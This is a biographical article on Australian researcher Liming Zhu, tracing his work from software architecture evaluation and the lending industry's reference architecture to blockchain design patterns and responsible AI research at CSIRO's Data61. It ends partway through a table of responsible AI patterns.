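# Liming Zhu: his career from software architecture to responsible AI

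## Software architecture research at UNSW and NICTA, to 2015

Liming Zhu is an Australian software engineering researcher who studies how to design large computer systems and, in recent years, how to build and run artificial intelligence responsibly. As of December 2026, he is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and a conjoint professor at UNSW, the University of New South Wales in Sydney. He previously headed Data61, CSIRO's digital and AI research unit, according to his official CSIRO profile, *Dr Liming Zhu*.

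Zhu worked from 2006 to 2015 at NICTA (National ICT Australia), a publicly funded centre for computing research, and received his doctorate from UNSW in 2007. The two institutions overlapped, and researchers around him listed both affiliations on their papers. In 2015, NICTA combined with a team from CSIRO, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation, which works across many sciences, to form Data61.

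### Judging a design before anyone builds it

The software architecture of a system is its main parts, the way they connect, and the design decisions that are hard to change later. One such decision is whether a bank keeps its accounts in one central database or keeps a copy at each branch.

Architecture matters mainly because it helps or hinders a system's quality attributes, which are properties of the whole system such as speed, security and ease of change. These properties are hard to add later, and improving one can worsen another. For example, encrypting every message makes the bank's software more secure but slower. The thesis *Design and Evaluation of Software Architecture* describes the architecture as setting the boundaries for the qualities a system can reach, which is why designers want an early indication of those qualities.

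Design patterns record some of what is known about such choices. A design pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring design problem, described along with its context, benefits and drawbacks. One familiar pattern keeps copies of often-used data close to the people who read it, which makes reading faster, but a copy can go out of date.

In his early research, Zhu studied how a team can judge an architecture while it exists only as drawings and documents. Most of the methods he worked with rely on scenarios, which are short, concrete descriptions of situations the system must handle. A scenario for the bank might be that the main server fails at midday and customers must be able to pay again within a minute. Reviewers trace each scenario through the proposed design, note where the design fails, and look for decisions that improve one quality but harm another.

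By the early 2000s there were many such methods and little agreement on how to choose among them. In *A Quality-Driven Systematic Approach for Architecting Distributed Software Applications*, Al-Naeem, Gorton, Ali Babar and colleagues (2005) described how two of the best-known methods fitted together. The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method takes an architecture as input and evaluates it. The Cost Benefit Analysis Method ranks competing strategies by the return on investment that stakeholders expect, but relies on other methods to propose those strategies.

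Ali Babar, Zhu and Jeffery (2004) developed a framework to help teams choose among software architecture evaluation methods. Muhammad Ali Babar was, like Zhu, a doctoral student at UNSW, and Ross Jeffery was a frequent co-author of both. The three built the framework from technical and non-technical features of the methods that practitioners commonly knew but had described only informally. They then used it to characterise eight methods, so that a team could see which ones addressed its needs. In the same year Ali Babar and Gorton compared four well-known scenario-based methods in a similar way in *Comparison of Scenario-Based Software Architecture Evaluation Methods*. Such comparisons show what each method claims to cover, but a controlled trial would be needed to determine which method finds the most faults.

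The framework paper almost certainly won the Australian Software Engineering Conference's Most Influential Paper Award for 2004–2014, which CSIRO lists without naming the paper. The two years most likely mark publication and prize, since CSIRO uses the same form, 2016–2026, for a 2016 paper that won a similar award in 2026. The identification rests on elimination, because the framework paper is the only one from the 2004 conference, held in Melbourne that April, in UNSW's *Select Publications*, the university's list of Zhu's work. The University of Adelaide's publication list for Ali Babar, *Professor Ali Babar*, marks prizes for some papers but mentions none for this one.

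Several researchers share Zhu's name, so attributing papers to him takes some care. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as *Liming Zhu 0001*, separate from four numbered namesakes, including a hydraulic engineer and a laser scientist. The UNSW list is less selective and includes a 1998 paper on routing with genetic algorithms and a 2009 paper on measuring curved optical surfaces, neither of which fits his field or his co-authors. The papers from these years that are safely his were written within a small group that includes Jeffery, Ali Babar, Ian Gorton, Mark Staples and Yan Liu.

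### The doctorate

Zhu's thesis narrowed the general problem to systems built on an application framework or middleware, which is ready-made code that handles tasks such as storing data or passing messages. Most modern business systems are built this way. The framework saves work but also restricts how the parts of a system can fit together. Existing evaluation methods did not explicitly account for these restrictions, so reviewers could spend effort on choices that the framework already determined. Zhu proposed four techniques, each for a different activity within a scenario-based evaluation.

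Zhu's first addition was to extract general scenarios from the patterns that a framework embodies. Reviewers usually collect scenarios by asking the people who will own or use the system, so the result depends on who is asked and what they happen to think of. A pattern's written description already records which qualities the pattern helps and which it harms, and a reader can turn each of these effects into a test. For example, the data-copying pattern above raises the question of what a customer sees when a copy is an hour old. Zhu, Ali Babar and Jeffery published this idea in two 2004 papers, one on mining patterns to support evaluation and one on distilling scenarios from them.

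The evidence for this technique is better than for the others. Zhu showed in a case study that it was feasible, and a colleague then ran a controlled experiment that found significant improvements in the quality of the scenarios. The experiment counts for more because someone other than the inventor ran it, even though the two were colleagues. The colleague was probably Ali Babar, who published an experiment on the value of information extracted from patterns, with Barbara Kitchenham and P. Maheshwari, at the Australian conference in 2006.

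The second technique was for systems whose architecture drawings are missing or wrong, as they often are. Reviewers of such a system may first have to recover its architecture from the code, which can take longer than the review if the system is large. Zhu used measurements of the code to guide a "just-in-time" reconstruction. Gorton and Zhu presented an experience report on tool support for this at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2005. In a case study, Zhu found a significant gain in efficiency in a complex environment, though one case cannot show how much other systems would benefit.

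Zhu's third technique dealt with performance, which is the hardest quality to assess on paper. The speed of a system built on a framework depends heavily on the framework, but a standard benchmark measures a different application, and writing a custom test for each candidate platform is slow and repetitive. Zhu, Gorton, Liu and Bui built a tool, MDAbench, that generates these tests. The engineer models what the test should exercise, separately from the details of the platform, and the tool generates the load-testing program and the code that collects the measurements. Case studies on two platforms, J2EE (a Java platform for business software) and web services, supported the claim that such benchmarks represent the eventual application more closely and take less effort to write.

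### Trade-offs and the Analytic Hierarchy Process

The fourth technique, which Zhu and his co-authors published in 2005, helps a team choose between two or three candidate designs when each is better at something different. It builds on the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a general method for making decisions with several competing criteria. Other researchers had already used AHP to compare architectures, as Al-Naeem and colleagues noted. Zhu's contribution was to analyse what underlies the ranking that AHP produces.

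AHP begins with pairwise comparisons. Instead of asking people to assign a weight to every quality attribute at once, which they do badly, it asks them to take two attributes at a time and judge how much more important one is than the other. Answers of this kind seldom agree perfectly. Someone may hold that speed matters twice as much as security and security three times as much as ease of change, and then decline to call speed six times as important as ease of change. AHP finds the set of weights, adding up to 1, that fits the answers best, and it measures how inconsistent they were. The same people then compare the designs in pairs on each attribute separately, and these comparisons give every design a score on every attribute. A design's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of the attribute:

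total = (weight of speed × score on speed) + (weight of ease of change × score on ease of change) + …

The design with the highest total ranks first. Suppose design A scores 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on ease of change, and design B scores the reverse. If speed has a weight of 0.6 and ease of change has the remaining 0.4, design A's total is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, and design B's is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46.

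| Weight of speed | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.34 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.46 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.54 | B |

The standard Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) ends with an overall score for each option, such as 0.54 and 0.46. Zhu saw that these scores do not show what the team is trading off or how easily the ranking could change.

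The first gap calls for a trade-off analysis. In the illustration, choosing A over B gains 0.4 on speed and loses 0.4 on ease of change. After weighting, the gain is 0.24 and the loss is 0.16, which leaves A ahead by 0.08. A team that sees only this margin might think the two designs are nearly equal, when they differ sharply and the differences almost cancel.

Sensitivity analysis fills the second gap by measuring how far each judgement would have to change to reverse the ranking. Here the ranking reverses if the weight of speed falls below 0.5, a shift of 0.1 that another group of stakeholders could easily produce. The ranking is even more sensitive to the comparison of the two designs on speed. If A's score fell from 0.7 to below about 0.63, with B's rising to match, B would win even with the weight left at 0.6. That comparison is therefore the critical judgement, and the one worth checking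 with a prototype or a measurement. The team can use the same calculation to see how well its choice would survive a later change in priorities, such as the owners caring more about ease of change in two years' time.

Zhu and his co-authors applied the analysis to a real distributed system described in earlier literature, using data from a commercial project. The result shows that the method reveals hidden consequences, but not whether teams that use it choose better designs. Sensitivity analysis also cannot correct scores that were poor guesses to begin with. The number of judgements required is a further limit. Comparing n designs in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements for every attribute, so ten designs and five attributes need 225. Researchers who later built a design tool kept AHP but restricted it to fewer than ten candidates and supplied it with results from automated analyses of performance,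 reliability and maintainability. They defined the novelty of their tool partly by contrast with Zhu's method, which is modest but independent evidence that others in the field used it as a point of reference.

### A reference architecture for the lending industry

Around the time he finished his doctorate, Zhu began to extend his work on qualities to systems that no single organisation controls, starting with those used for home loans. An Australian mortgage passes between lenders, brokers, property valuers and others, each with its own software. Hearne wrote to a parliamentary inquiry on behalf of the Lending Industry XML Initiative (LIXI), describing it as a non-profit body formed by senior participants in the mortgage industry to develop standards that would remove barriers to exchanging data. XML is a text format that labels each piece of information, and LIXI had used it to define a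 shared vocabulary called the Credit Application Language.

LIXI approached Tosic and Kannengiesser's group at NICTA for help with the lending industry's business processes, the two recalled in *Improving Business Processes in the Australian Lending Industry* (2008). The first target was valuation, in which a lender asks a valuer what a property is worth. Banks often faxed the request, and the valuer took it to the property and marked off a checklist on a notepad, Paul Mackie of NICTA told Computerwoche for *Australian lending industry's e-commerce standards set*. LIXI's chief executive, Socrates Vasiliadis, chose valuation because it was a fairly self-contained problem for which companies kept writing similar software.

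Lenders' and valuers' systems could still be incompatible even when they shared a vocabulary. Zhu, Staples and Tosic explained in *On Creating Industry-Wide Reference Architectures* (2008) that a standard covering only the data, with perhaps a few patterns of message exchange, leaves each organisation a great deal of room for interpretation. Two lenders could use the same label for a property's address and still disagree about whether a valuer must acknowledge a request at once, or about how to cancel one. A valuer's software that worked with the first lender would then fail with the second. In CeBIT Australia's *NICTA speeds loan approvals* (2007), Mackie described the goal as letting every party evolve without re-engineering its interfaces for each new business partner.

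The researchers responded with a reference architecture, a general design that can be adapted for particular systems of the same class. Reference architectures usually prescribe structure, meaning the components a system should have and the connections between them. Zhu and colleagues deliberately left structure out because mortgage businesses as different as a large bank and a small valuation firm have little reason to build their software alike, and neither could be made to. Their architecture consisted of rules centred on quality attributes, above all interoperability, the ability of separately built systems to work together. To give an invented example, a rule might require every receiver to ignore fields it does not recognise, so that an older system keeps working when a partner adds something new. Such a rule constrains how a system behaves towards others, but the owner can still decide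 how it works internally.

The hard part is deciding how much the standard should prescribe, because too few rules leave the old room for interpretation and too many lead companies to reject it. Zhu and colleagues devised new methods for analysing interoperability and for evaluating an architecture at the level of an industry, where no single owner can state the requirements. One lesson was that a reference architecture has to match how the industry is organised.

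LIXI and NICTA launched the valuation protocols in March 2007 with a forecast that they would cut a two-day process to two hours. CeBIT Australia applied the figure to the valuation stage alone, and Computerwoche to the processing of the whole loan application. The narrower reading is more plausible because the protocols covered only dealings between banks and valuers. The following year, Zhu and colleagues reported that the industry had adopted the first reference architecture, with positive effects. Computerworld's *New reference tool provides up-to-date loan information* described a second joint LIXI and NICTA product, Visible Loans, which let lenders send changes in rates and fees straight to brokers, who until then had relied on faxes and e-mails.

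CSIRO still counts the LIXI work among Zhu's achievements and credits it with making data exchange more efficient across the lending sector. LIXI seems to have found the work useful, since the industry asked for help and the partnership went on to a second product. However, all the statements about the work's effects come from the organisations that produced it, and none reports a measured saving in place of the two-hour forecast.

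### From architecture to operations

Zhu held various posts at NICTA and rose to lead a research group. His papers from the period extended beyond evaluation. Some described simulations of delays and cost overruns in software product lines, which are families of related programs built from shared parts. In 2012 he, Jeffery, Staples, Gerwin Klein and others presented a paper on large-scale formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The paper examined verification as a process that managers have to plan and staff.

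By the end of his time at NICTA, Zhu had turned his attention to what happens after software is designed. In 2015 he published *DevOps: A Software Architect's Perspective* with Len Bass and Ingo Weber. The word DevOps joins "development" and "operations", the jobs of writing software and keeping it running, which companies had traditionally given to separate departments. It refers to practices that help a programmer's changes reach customers quickly and safely, such as automatic testing and releasing many small updates instead of a few large ones. A team can release one part of a system on its own only if the architecture lets that part change without breaking other parts. Architects therefore have to weigh ease of deployment against other quality attributes. Bass, a veteran writer on software architecture, had already co-authored a workshop paper with Zhu in 2007 on the performance of web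 services.

Two other partnerships from these years outlasted NICTA. By 2008 Xiwei Xu was writing with Zhu about how to represent business processes that run across many independent organisations, the kind of problem the lending industry had posed. In 2013 Xu and Zhu began publishing with Qinghua Lu on failures in the interfaces that programs use to control cloud services, and on keeping applications available in the cloud.

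## Directing a Data61 research program and designing with blockchain, 2015 to 2020

In its 2014 budget, the Australian government gave NICTA two more years of federal money, after which the centre would have to fund itself. Matthew James, who reviewed the science measures for the Parliamentary Library, put this final funding at A$84.9 million. The same budget cut CSIRO's general research funding by A$111.4 million over four years. According to the CSIRO Staff Association's *Data61 transfer complete* (2016), NICTA's chief executive, Hugh Durrant-Whyte, argued that no research organisation relies entirely on outside income. NICTA did not want to merge with CSIRO, and Durrant-Whyte led its search for other money until he resigned in late 2014, according to Information Age's *CSIRO NICTA merger goes ahead*.

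On 28 August 2015, ministers Macfarlane and Turnbull (2015) announced in *CSIRO NICTA join forces* that researchers from CSIRO and NICTA would form Data61 under Adrian Turner, an Australian entrepreneur returning from Silicon Valley. Each organisation contributed about 350 staff. The announcement included no new funding, and CSIRO had earlier signalled that as many as 200 NICTA staff could lose their jobs, according to iTnews' *NICTA no more as CSIRO takes over*.

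That December the government released an innovation plan that included $75 million for Data61, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Innovation agenda a turning point for Australian science*. Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull, who released the plan, had defended the end of NICTA's funding when he was communications minister. When the merger was complete in 2016, the CSIRO Staff Association counted 13 redundancies, three of them forced.

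### The program and the professorship

Zhu moved to Data61 with his NICTA colleagues and became director of Software and Computational Systems, one of its four research programs. The program had more than 200 people, and CSIRO's *Our People* lists their fields as including data platforms, scientific simulation, satellite imagery, cybersecurity, privacy, blockchain, software engineering and the representation of laws in software. The group working on the security of distributed systems had more than 30 staff and 50 doctoral students. Nobody could do research across so wide a range, so the program's results are weak evidence of what Zhu himself researched. His papers from these years are mainly about running software in the cloud, releasing it frequently, storing data efficiently and, increasingly, blockchain.

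Zhu was also a conjoint professor at UNSW, a title for people employed elsewhere who contribute to the university's teaching or research. According to his UNSW staff page, he taught software architecture there and was the primary supervisor of six doctoral students who completed their degrees. The page is headed "Adjunct Professor", but its text describes him as a conjoint full professor. Neither that page nor his CSIRO profile includes a start date for the appointment. Several of his Data61 colleagues held conjoint posts at a lower rank.

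One of these colleagues, Xiwei Xu, had written with Zhu since 2008, became a conjoint senior lecturer at UNSW, and came to lead the Software Systems group in his program. She began studying blockchain as a software architecture problem in 2015, according to the bookseller Abbey's author biographies for *Architecture for Blockchain Applications*. Xu wrote that book with Ingo Weber and Mark Staples, and CSIRO calls it the first textbook on designing blockchain applications. She then based a UNSW course on it. Xu is the first author of all the main blockchain papers discussed below, and Zhu co-wrote those papers but not the book, so she probably contributed most to the approach.

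### Blockchain as a connector

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers that need not trust one another. New entries, called transactions, go into blocks, and each block contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data in the block before it. Anyone who alters an old entry changes its block's hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next block. Every computer in the network, or node, keeps a full copy of the record and checks new transactions against the same rules. Bitcoin used this design for money. Later blockchains such as Ethereum also run smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that can, for instance, hold a payment until both sides have met their obligations.

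In April 2016, Xu, Pautasso and colleagues proposed in *The Blockchain as a Software Connector* that architects treat a blockchain as a software connector, the part of a system through which other parts communicate and coordinate. File transfers, message queues and shared databases are also connectors. Architects could then compare a blockchain with these alternatives on speed, security, privacy and cost, as Zhu's earlier methods compared whole designs. The idea also suited the problem he had met in the lending industry, where firms had to work together although none was in charge. Integration projects sometimes struggle to find a central party that every participant trusts, and a blockchain lets them do without one.

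In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues list four services that connectors can provide, three of which apply to blockchain. The first is communication. For example, a property valuer could write a valuation into a transaction for the lender to read. The second is coordination, which means passing control from one component to another. The valuer's transaction could call a smart contract that starts the next step of the loan. The third is facilitation, which covers tasks that help the exchange run smoothly, such as checking transactions, settling payments, managing permissions and rewarding nodes. The fourth, conversion between incompatible interfaces, is not listed for blockchain. Two firms that label their data differently would still need a common vocabulary like the one LIXI had built.

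The closest alternative is a shared database, and the slides compare the two point by point:

| | Blockchain | Shared database |
|---|---|---|
| Changing data | Participants can only add transactions | Users can create, read, update and delete |
| Copies | Every node holds everything | One or several main copies, which other copies may follow |
| Agreement | A majority of nodes decides, even if some are faulty or dishonest | The database servers coordinate with one another |
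| Rules | Every node checks every transaction | The database enforces its own constraints |

The features that make a blockchain trustworthy also make it slow and expensive, since every node repeats the work and stores the result. Public blockchains handled between 3 and 20 transactions a second in 2016, compared with about 2,000 for the Visa card network. Storing one kilobyte on Ethereum cost around $0.32, so storing a five-megabyte valuation report with photographs would have cost about $1,600.

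The architect therefore has to decide what to put on the chain. All participants can check the data and programs there, but space and computing power are scarce. Work done elsewhere is cheaper and fits existing systems more easily, though the participants must trust whoever does it. In the web application that Xu and colleagues sketched, the blockchain held small items and descriptions of data, while an ordinary database held most of the data.

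Designers must also decide who may join. A public blockchain lets anyone read and add entries, which makes it transparent and very hard to rewrite, but each write costs money and confidentiality depends on encryption. It also has to withstand people who pose as many participants at once. In a consortium blockchain, a fixed group of organisations controls the agreement process, so the system can run faster and more cheaply, but that small group can also agree to reverse an entry. In a private blockchain, only one organisation can write entries, and outsiders must again trust its owner, which removes much of the reason for having a blockchain.

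Designers must also choose how long an application waits before it relies on a new entry. Two nodes may add different blocks at nearly the same time, and since the network eventually keeps only one, a recent transaction can drop out of the record. Each later block makes this less likely. According to *An Extended Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications* (Xu, Pautasso and colleagues, 2025), waiting for a transaction's own block and five more takes about an hour on Bitcoin, which adds a block every ten minutes. The paper gives a wait of about three minutes for Ethereum, based on 11 confirming blocks and a new block every 14 seconds, but this describes the network before it replaced mining in 2022. An application that waits for fewer blocks responds sooner but may act on a payment that later disappears.

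Smart contracts also cannot directly access data outside the blockchain. If a contract should pay out when a parcel arrives, a component called an oracle must report the arrival. The nodes can verify the oracle's signature on the report, but they cannot verify that the parcel arrived, so the participants again have to trust another party. Using several oracles and taking a vote among their reports reduces this dependence, but it costs more and takes longer.

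The 2016 paper was meant to help designers decide whether to use a blockchain at all. A conventional database is the better choice where the participants already have a central party they trust. It also suits data that are bulky, confidential or often need correcting, and services that must handle thousands of transactions a second. Some of Zhu's colleagues, including Xu and Weber, later compared the expense of blockchain with that of ordinary cloud services in a paper listed on CSIRO's *Architecture and Analytics Platforms*, and called the difference "the cost of distrust". A blockchain is worth the extra expense only where distrust would otherwise cost more.

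Xu and colleagues drew their advice from Data61 projects, two of which they described in detail. One was a registry for open data, in which a dataset might pass from a government agency to a weather service that improves and resells it. Owners registered a dataset by recording its description and conditions of use. Customers posted a job, the system checked it against those conditions, the analysis ran, and the blockchain recorded who paid how much to whom. The aim was to pay each owner according to what their data contributed.

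The second project supported contract negotiations between organisations that could not agree on who should control the process. A blockchain took the place of a trusted intermediary and kept a tamper-proof log of every proposal, agreement and amendment. Tasks such as generating encryption keys were handled outside the blockchain. A third project concerned smart meters. These cases show that such designs can be built, but the speeds and prices in the slides describe public networks in general and do not measure how well the projects worked.

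The conference gave the paper its Most Influential Paper award in 2026, ten years after publication. According to ICSA's *Most Influential Papers*, three committee members from industry vote on the industrial impact of the five most cited papers from the earlier year. The award is better evidence of influence than any official profile because people outside CSIRO chose the winner. However, only papers from one conference were eligible, and the award does not show that blockchain systems succeeded in practice.

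### From a taxonomy to patterns

Blockchain products differed greatly, so treating blockchain as one connector left open the question of which one to use. *A Taxonomy of Blockchain-based Systems for Architecture Design* (Xu, Weber and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by classifying types and configurations of blockchain and their effects on a system's qualities. Zhu was again a co-author, with Staples and Len Bass. The classification covers choices as small as where to store data. Placing data inside a transaction is cheapest, while using a smart contract's own storage makes the data easier to work with but restricts its type and length.

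Xu, Pautasso, Zhu and Weber, joined by Qinghua Lu, next recorded whole solutions as design patterns. *A Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications* (2018) groups these into four types: patterns for dealing with the outside world, managing data, security and structuring smart contracts. The extended 2025 version has 19 patterns and adds a fifth type, for how users interact with an application. Some patterns exist only because of how blockchains work, and others adapt older solutions.

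The off-chain data storage pattern shows how an entry in the collection works. Its context is an application that needs a blockchain to guarantee that a large body of data stays unaltered. The problem is that blocks are small and every node permanently stores all the data in them, but data stored elsewhere lacks the blockchain's protection. The designer has to balance integrity against capacity and cost. A public blockchain charges once for writing data, while a cloud service charges for as long as it stores the data.

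The solution is to keep the data elsewhere and put only their hash on the blockchain, perhaps with a link to the file. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and changing even one bit of the file changes the result. The lender from the earlier example would keep the five-megabyte report on its own server and record the report's hash on the blockchain when the report arrived. If a dispute arose two years later, anyone with the report could compute its hash and compare it with the recorded one. A match would show that nobody had altered the report since. At the 2016 rate, storing those 32 bytes would have cost about one cent, plus the basic transaction fee, instead of $1,600.

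Storing only the hash on the blockchain costs less but gives the report less protection. The hash reveals that someone has changed the report but cannot prevent the change or restore the original. If the server loses the file, only the hash remains. The parties also need a separate way to send each other the data. Known uses include Proof-of-Existence, a service that records a document's hash on Bitcoin to show that the document existed at a certain time.

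Patterns also build on one another. The contract negotiation project had linked a smart contract to a paper one, and the collection turns that link into a pattern. The smart contract should hold a hash of the legal agreement, and the agreement should include the smart contract's address. Because adding the address changes the agreement's hash, the developer first puts the smart contract on the blockchain with an empty field for the hash. The developer then writes the contract's address into the agreement, computes the hash of the finished agreement, and adds it to the smart contract.

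In several entries, Xu and colleagues describe the limits of blockchains. A token may represent a bar of gold, but the blockchain guarantees only the token's integrity, not that the gold is real. A court order or bankruptcy can also change who owns the gold without any record on the blockchain. Users can encrypt confidential data before storing them, but nobody can revoke access from a person who has the key, and the data remain on the blockchain, where people could try to break the encryption in the future.

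The known uses are evidence that people had built such solutions, but they do not show that these outperformed alternatives. CSIRO's *Resources*, a page that lists the group's pattern papers, similarly warns that the examples are not necessarily the best implementations. It also lists a follow-up, a 2021 model by Xu, Zhu and others for choosing among the patterns. By then the group was combining blockchain with machine learning, which led to work on making AI systems accountable.

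### Standards and the Consumer Data Right

From 2016 to 2024, Zhu also chaired the Standards Australia committee on blockchain and distributed ledgers, the broader class of shared records that includes blockchain. The committee was the Australian side of work at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where technical committee TC 307 writes international standards in the field. Data61's representative on it was a colleague of Zhu's whom CSIRO identifies only as Mark. He was almost certainly Mark Staples, whose post and research match the description and who published an article in 2018 on whether a blockchain standard could reach consensus.

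CSIRO credits Zhu with contributions to ISO's blockchain standards but names none of them, and a chairman's contributions are hard to trace because committees publish jointly. His eight years as chairman still show a long commitment to the work. His fellowship of Blockchain Australia, which began in 2019, also shows his standing in the industry.

His other role concerned the Consumer Data Right, an Australian law that lets customers have a business pass the data it holds about them to another business. Someone comparing home loans, for example, can ask a bank to send their account records to a rival. This works only if the firms use the same data formats and secure transfer methods, and Data61 set the technical standards for both. The task resembled the earlier one in the lending industry, but this time it was backed by law.

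CSIRO says that Zhu helped lead the establishment of the standards body, but does not specify which decisions he made or which standards he worked on. Between 2017 and 2019, he also published a series of papers with Sung Une Lee and Ross Jeffery on a related subject, data governance in platform ecosystems. The papers address who should make decisions about data when many organisations supply and use it through a shared platform.

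## The turn to responsible AI with Lu, Xu and Whittle, 2020 to 2024

Jon Whittle became director of Data61 in July 2020, moving from Monash University in Melbourne, where he had been dean of information technology. His research interests were close to Zhu's. He had begun his career in AI, working on programs that prove mathematical theorems, and then applied AI to software engineering at NASA. He told Donnellan (2020), in an interview for CSIRO, that he had more recently become interested in building values and ethics into software by changing how developers work.

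Riley, in *Data61's Whittle marks a change in focus*, saw Whittle's appointment as softening Adrian Turner's drive for commercial results. Whittle also ranked lower than Turner had, as a director without a seat on CSIRO's executive team. Zhu kept his own program and, according to CSIRO, also directed Data61's Engineering and Design program in 2020–2021 and led a CSIRO mission on protecting critical infrastructure in 2022–2023.

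### The 2021 strategy and the seL4 group

In 2021 Data61 adopted a strategy that put AI first. CSIRO had just announced $100 million over four years for five areas of science and technology, including AI, and the federal budget set aside $50 million for a national AI centre within Data61.

At the same time, CSIRO broke up the Trustworthy Systems group, which had developed seL4 at NICTA. seL4 is a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Because a flaw in the kernel can expose everything that runs on it, the group produced a computer-checked mathematical proof that seL4 was correct. Defence and aerospace systems have since used seL4.

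A CSIRO spokesperson explained the decision in iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*, saying that the group's methods were mature and now well supported outside CSIRO, and that the agency wanted to strengthen its work on cybersecurity and newer subjects such as trustworthy AI. The wider restructure could affect up to 70 staff, though CSIRO expected the number to be lower because it had recently created about 100 positions.

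Gernot Heiser, the UNSW professor who founded the group, called its break-up a "sad day for Australian computer science". He pointed out that seL4 was still the only verified kernel for RISC-V, a family of processors. He said seL4 would survive because a foundation set up a year earlier could support it if more members joined. This partly confirms CSIRO's claim about outside support, although the group had arranged that support itself as a precaution. iTnews attributed the decision to CSIRO and did not mention Zhu, who in 2012 had co-written a paper on managing this kind of verification.

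### Who did what

Qinghua Lu led most of the group's work on responsible AI. She received her doctorate from UNSW in 2013, according to the author biographies on InformIT's *Jon Whittle* page. By March 2022 she led Data61's Software Engineering for AI team and was science lead for its responsible AI research, according to Donnellan's *Spotlight on women in tech* (2022). She now heads the Software Systems group and is the only Australian among 40 experts on a United Nations scientific panel on AI, according to CSIRO's *Dr Qinghua Lu*.

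Lu is first author and Zhu second author of the interview study, the research roadmap, the pattern catalogue and the reference architecture described below, so Lu probably did the largest share of the work on them. Zhu was first author of the 2021 chapter that set out the argument behind much of this work. Whittle brought experience researching human values in software, and he made the case to other engineers. He gave the keynote "Why Software Engineers are the Key to Building AI Systems Responsibly" at a 2022 workshop that Lu and Xu chaired. The keynote is listed in the programme of ICSE (2022), the International Conference on Software Engineering.

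### Why principles were not enough

By 2021, governments, companies and research bodies had published nearly a hundred sets of principles for ethical AI, which broadly agreed with one another. Australia's set has eight principles: wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, contestability, and accountability. Contestability means people can challenge a decision that significantly affects them.

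The group's central claim was that developers had broad principles and specialized algorithms to help them, but little in between. A programmer told that a system should respect human autonomy still does not know what to build or how to test it. Researchers had devised algorithms that satisfy mathematical definitions of fairness or privacy, but these cover only a few of the principles and apply to the AI model, not the system around it. In a lending system, for example, the model might score applicants fairly while the database supplies it with outdated incomes and the website offers no way to appeal.

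In *AI and Ethics*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied Zhu's earlier methods to this gap. They treated the first five Australian principles as similar to quality attributes, which architects already know how to specify, trade off and check. The other three require the system or its owner to provide functions, such as a way to challenge a decision or a record of who approved it.

They also distinguished trustworthiness, which is how well a system behaves, from trust, which is a person's estimate of how it will behave. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves, so developers need to produce evidence each audience can understand. An AI specialist can inspect an algorithm, but a farmer may get more from an explanation of where the data went.

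Developers give an AI system an objective and let the system work out how to reach it, but they cannot list in advance every side effect it should avoid. Ordinary software has this difficulty to a lesser degree. Zhu and colleagues connected this difficulty to the value alignment problem, which is how to ensure that optimising an objective produces what people actually want. They concluded that no single safeguard could guarantee a good outcome and that monitoring after release was essential.

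The chapter's example was a project to predict crop yields from satellite images and farm data. The team had protected the farmers' data well and checked the model for unfairness, and two members built fairness-aware models in parallel. The review also found that the team had considered misuse of the data but not of the predictions, and had stated its wellbeing goals too broadly to measure. Farmers who withdrew could have their data deleted, but the model already trained on it would not change immediately. Because the team applied the framework only retrospectively, the example shows that the framework can reveal omissions but not that it would have prevented them.

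### What 21 scientists and engineers said

Between February and April 2021, three interviewers from different research backgrounds spoke to 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers who worked with AI. They recruited participants through e-mails and recommendations, and stopped when interviews no longer produced new views. The median interview lasted 37 minutes. According to *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), one of two main papers on the interviews, each participant received a summary of the eight principles beforehand and discussed the three or four most relevant to their work.

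The other paper, *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), reported 13 findings. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17, but fairness in only 10 and human-centred values in 3. Teams typically assessed ethical risk once, although a system that keeps learning can develop new risks later. Requirements such as environmental benefit were either missing or too vague to test. One participant felt good about working on a project that would help the environment, but that goal is hard to turn into a software test.

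Participants also described conflicts between principles. Removing personal details protects privacy but can make a model less accurate, and one team had chosen a slightly less accurate model because it was easier to explain. Lu and colleagues found that developers usually settled such conflicts themselves by favouring one principle over another, when the people affected should have weighed the trade-off. Participants strongly wanted to monitor systems after release, and some wanted better records of which data, code and settings produced each version of a model.

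The findings come from a single organisation, a limitation acknowledged in both papers. Lu and colleagues still believed the findings would apply to most AI development teams, while Sanderson and colleagues said only that they could be relevant to many. Most participants were researchers who concentrated on building models, so their limited attention to the rest of the system may reflect their jobs. A bank's software team might have answered differently.

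### From a roadmap to a catalogue of patterns

The group next looked for solutions. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 159 studies and sorted their proposals into governance, development process and system design. It also argued that software engineers should lead such work, even though it needs social scientists and others, because the work finally reaches society as a working system. The paper won a distinguished paper award from the Association for Computing Machinery.

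For *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), Lu, Zhu and colleagues widened the search to what companies and governments had published outside academic journals. They collected material up to July 2022 and excluded items that dealt only with high-level principles or only with algorithms. This left 205 academic items and 69 from other sources. When several sources described a similar solution, they turned it into a pattern and recorded its benefits, drawbacks and known uses, as they had done for blockchain.

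The catalogue divides the patterns into three groups. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, in which Lu, Zhu and others applied the approach to one industry, gives the number of patterns in each group. The total was 63 in 2023.

| Group | Number | What the patterns cover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 24 | Rules and responsibilities in an industry, organisation or team | An independent board investigates failures |
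| Process | 17 | How developers specify, build, test and release a system | A team releases a new version to a few users first |
| Product | 22 | Parts and features of the system itself | A "black box" records data for use after an accident |

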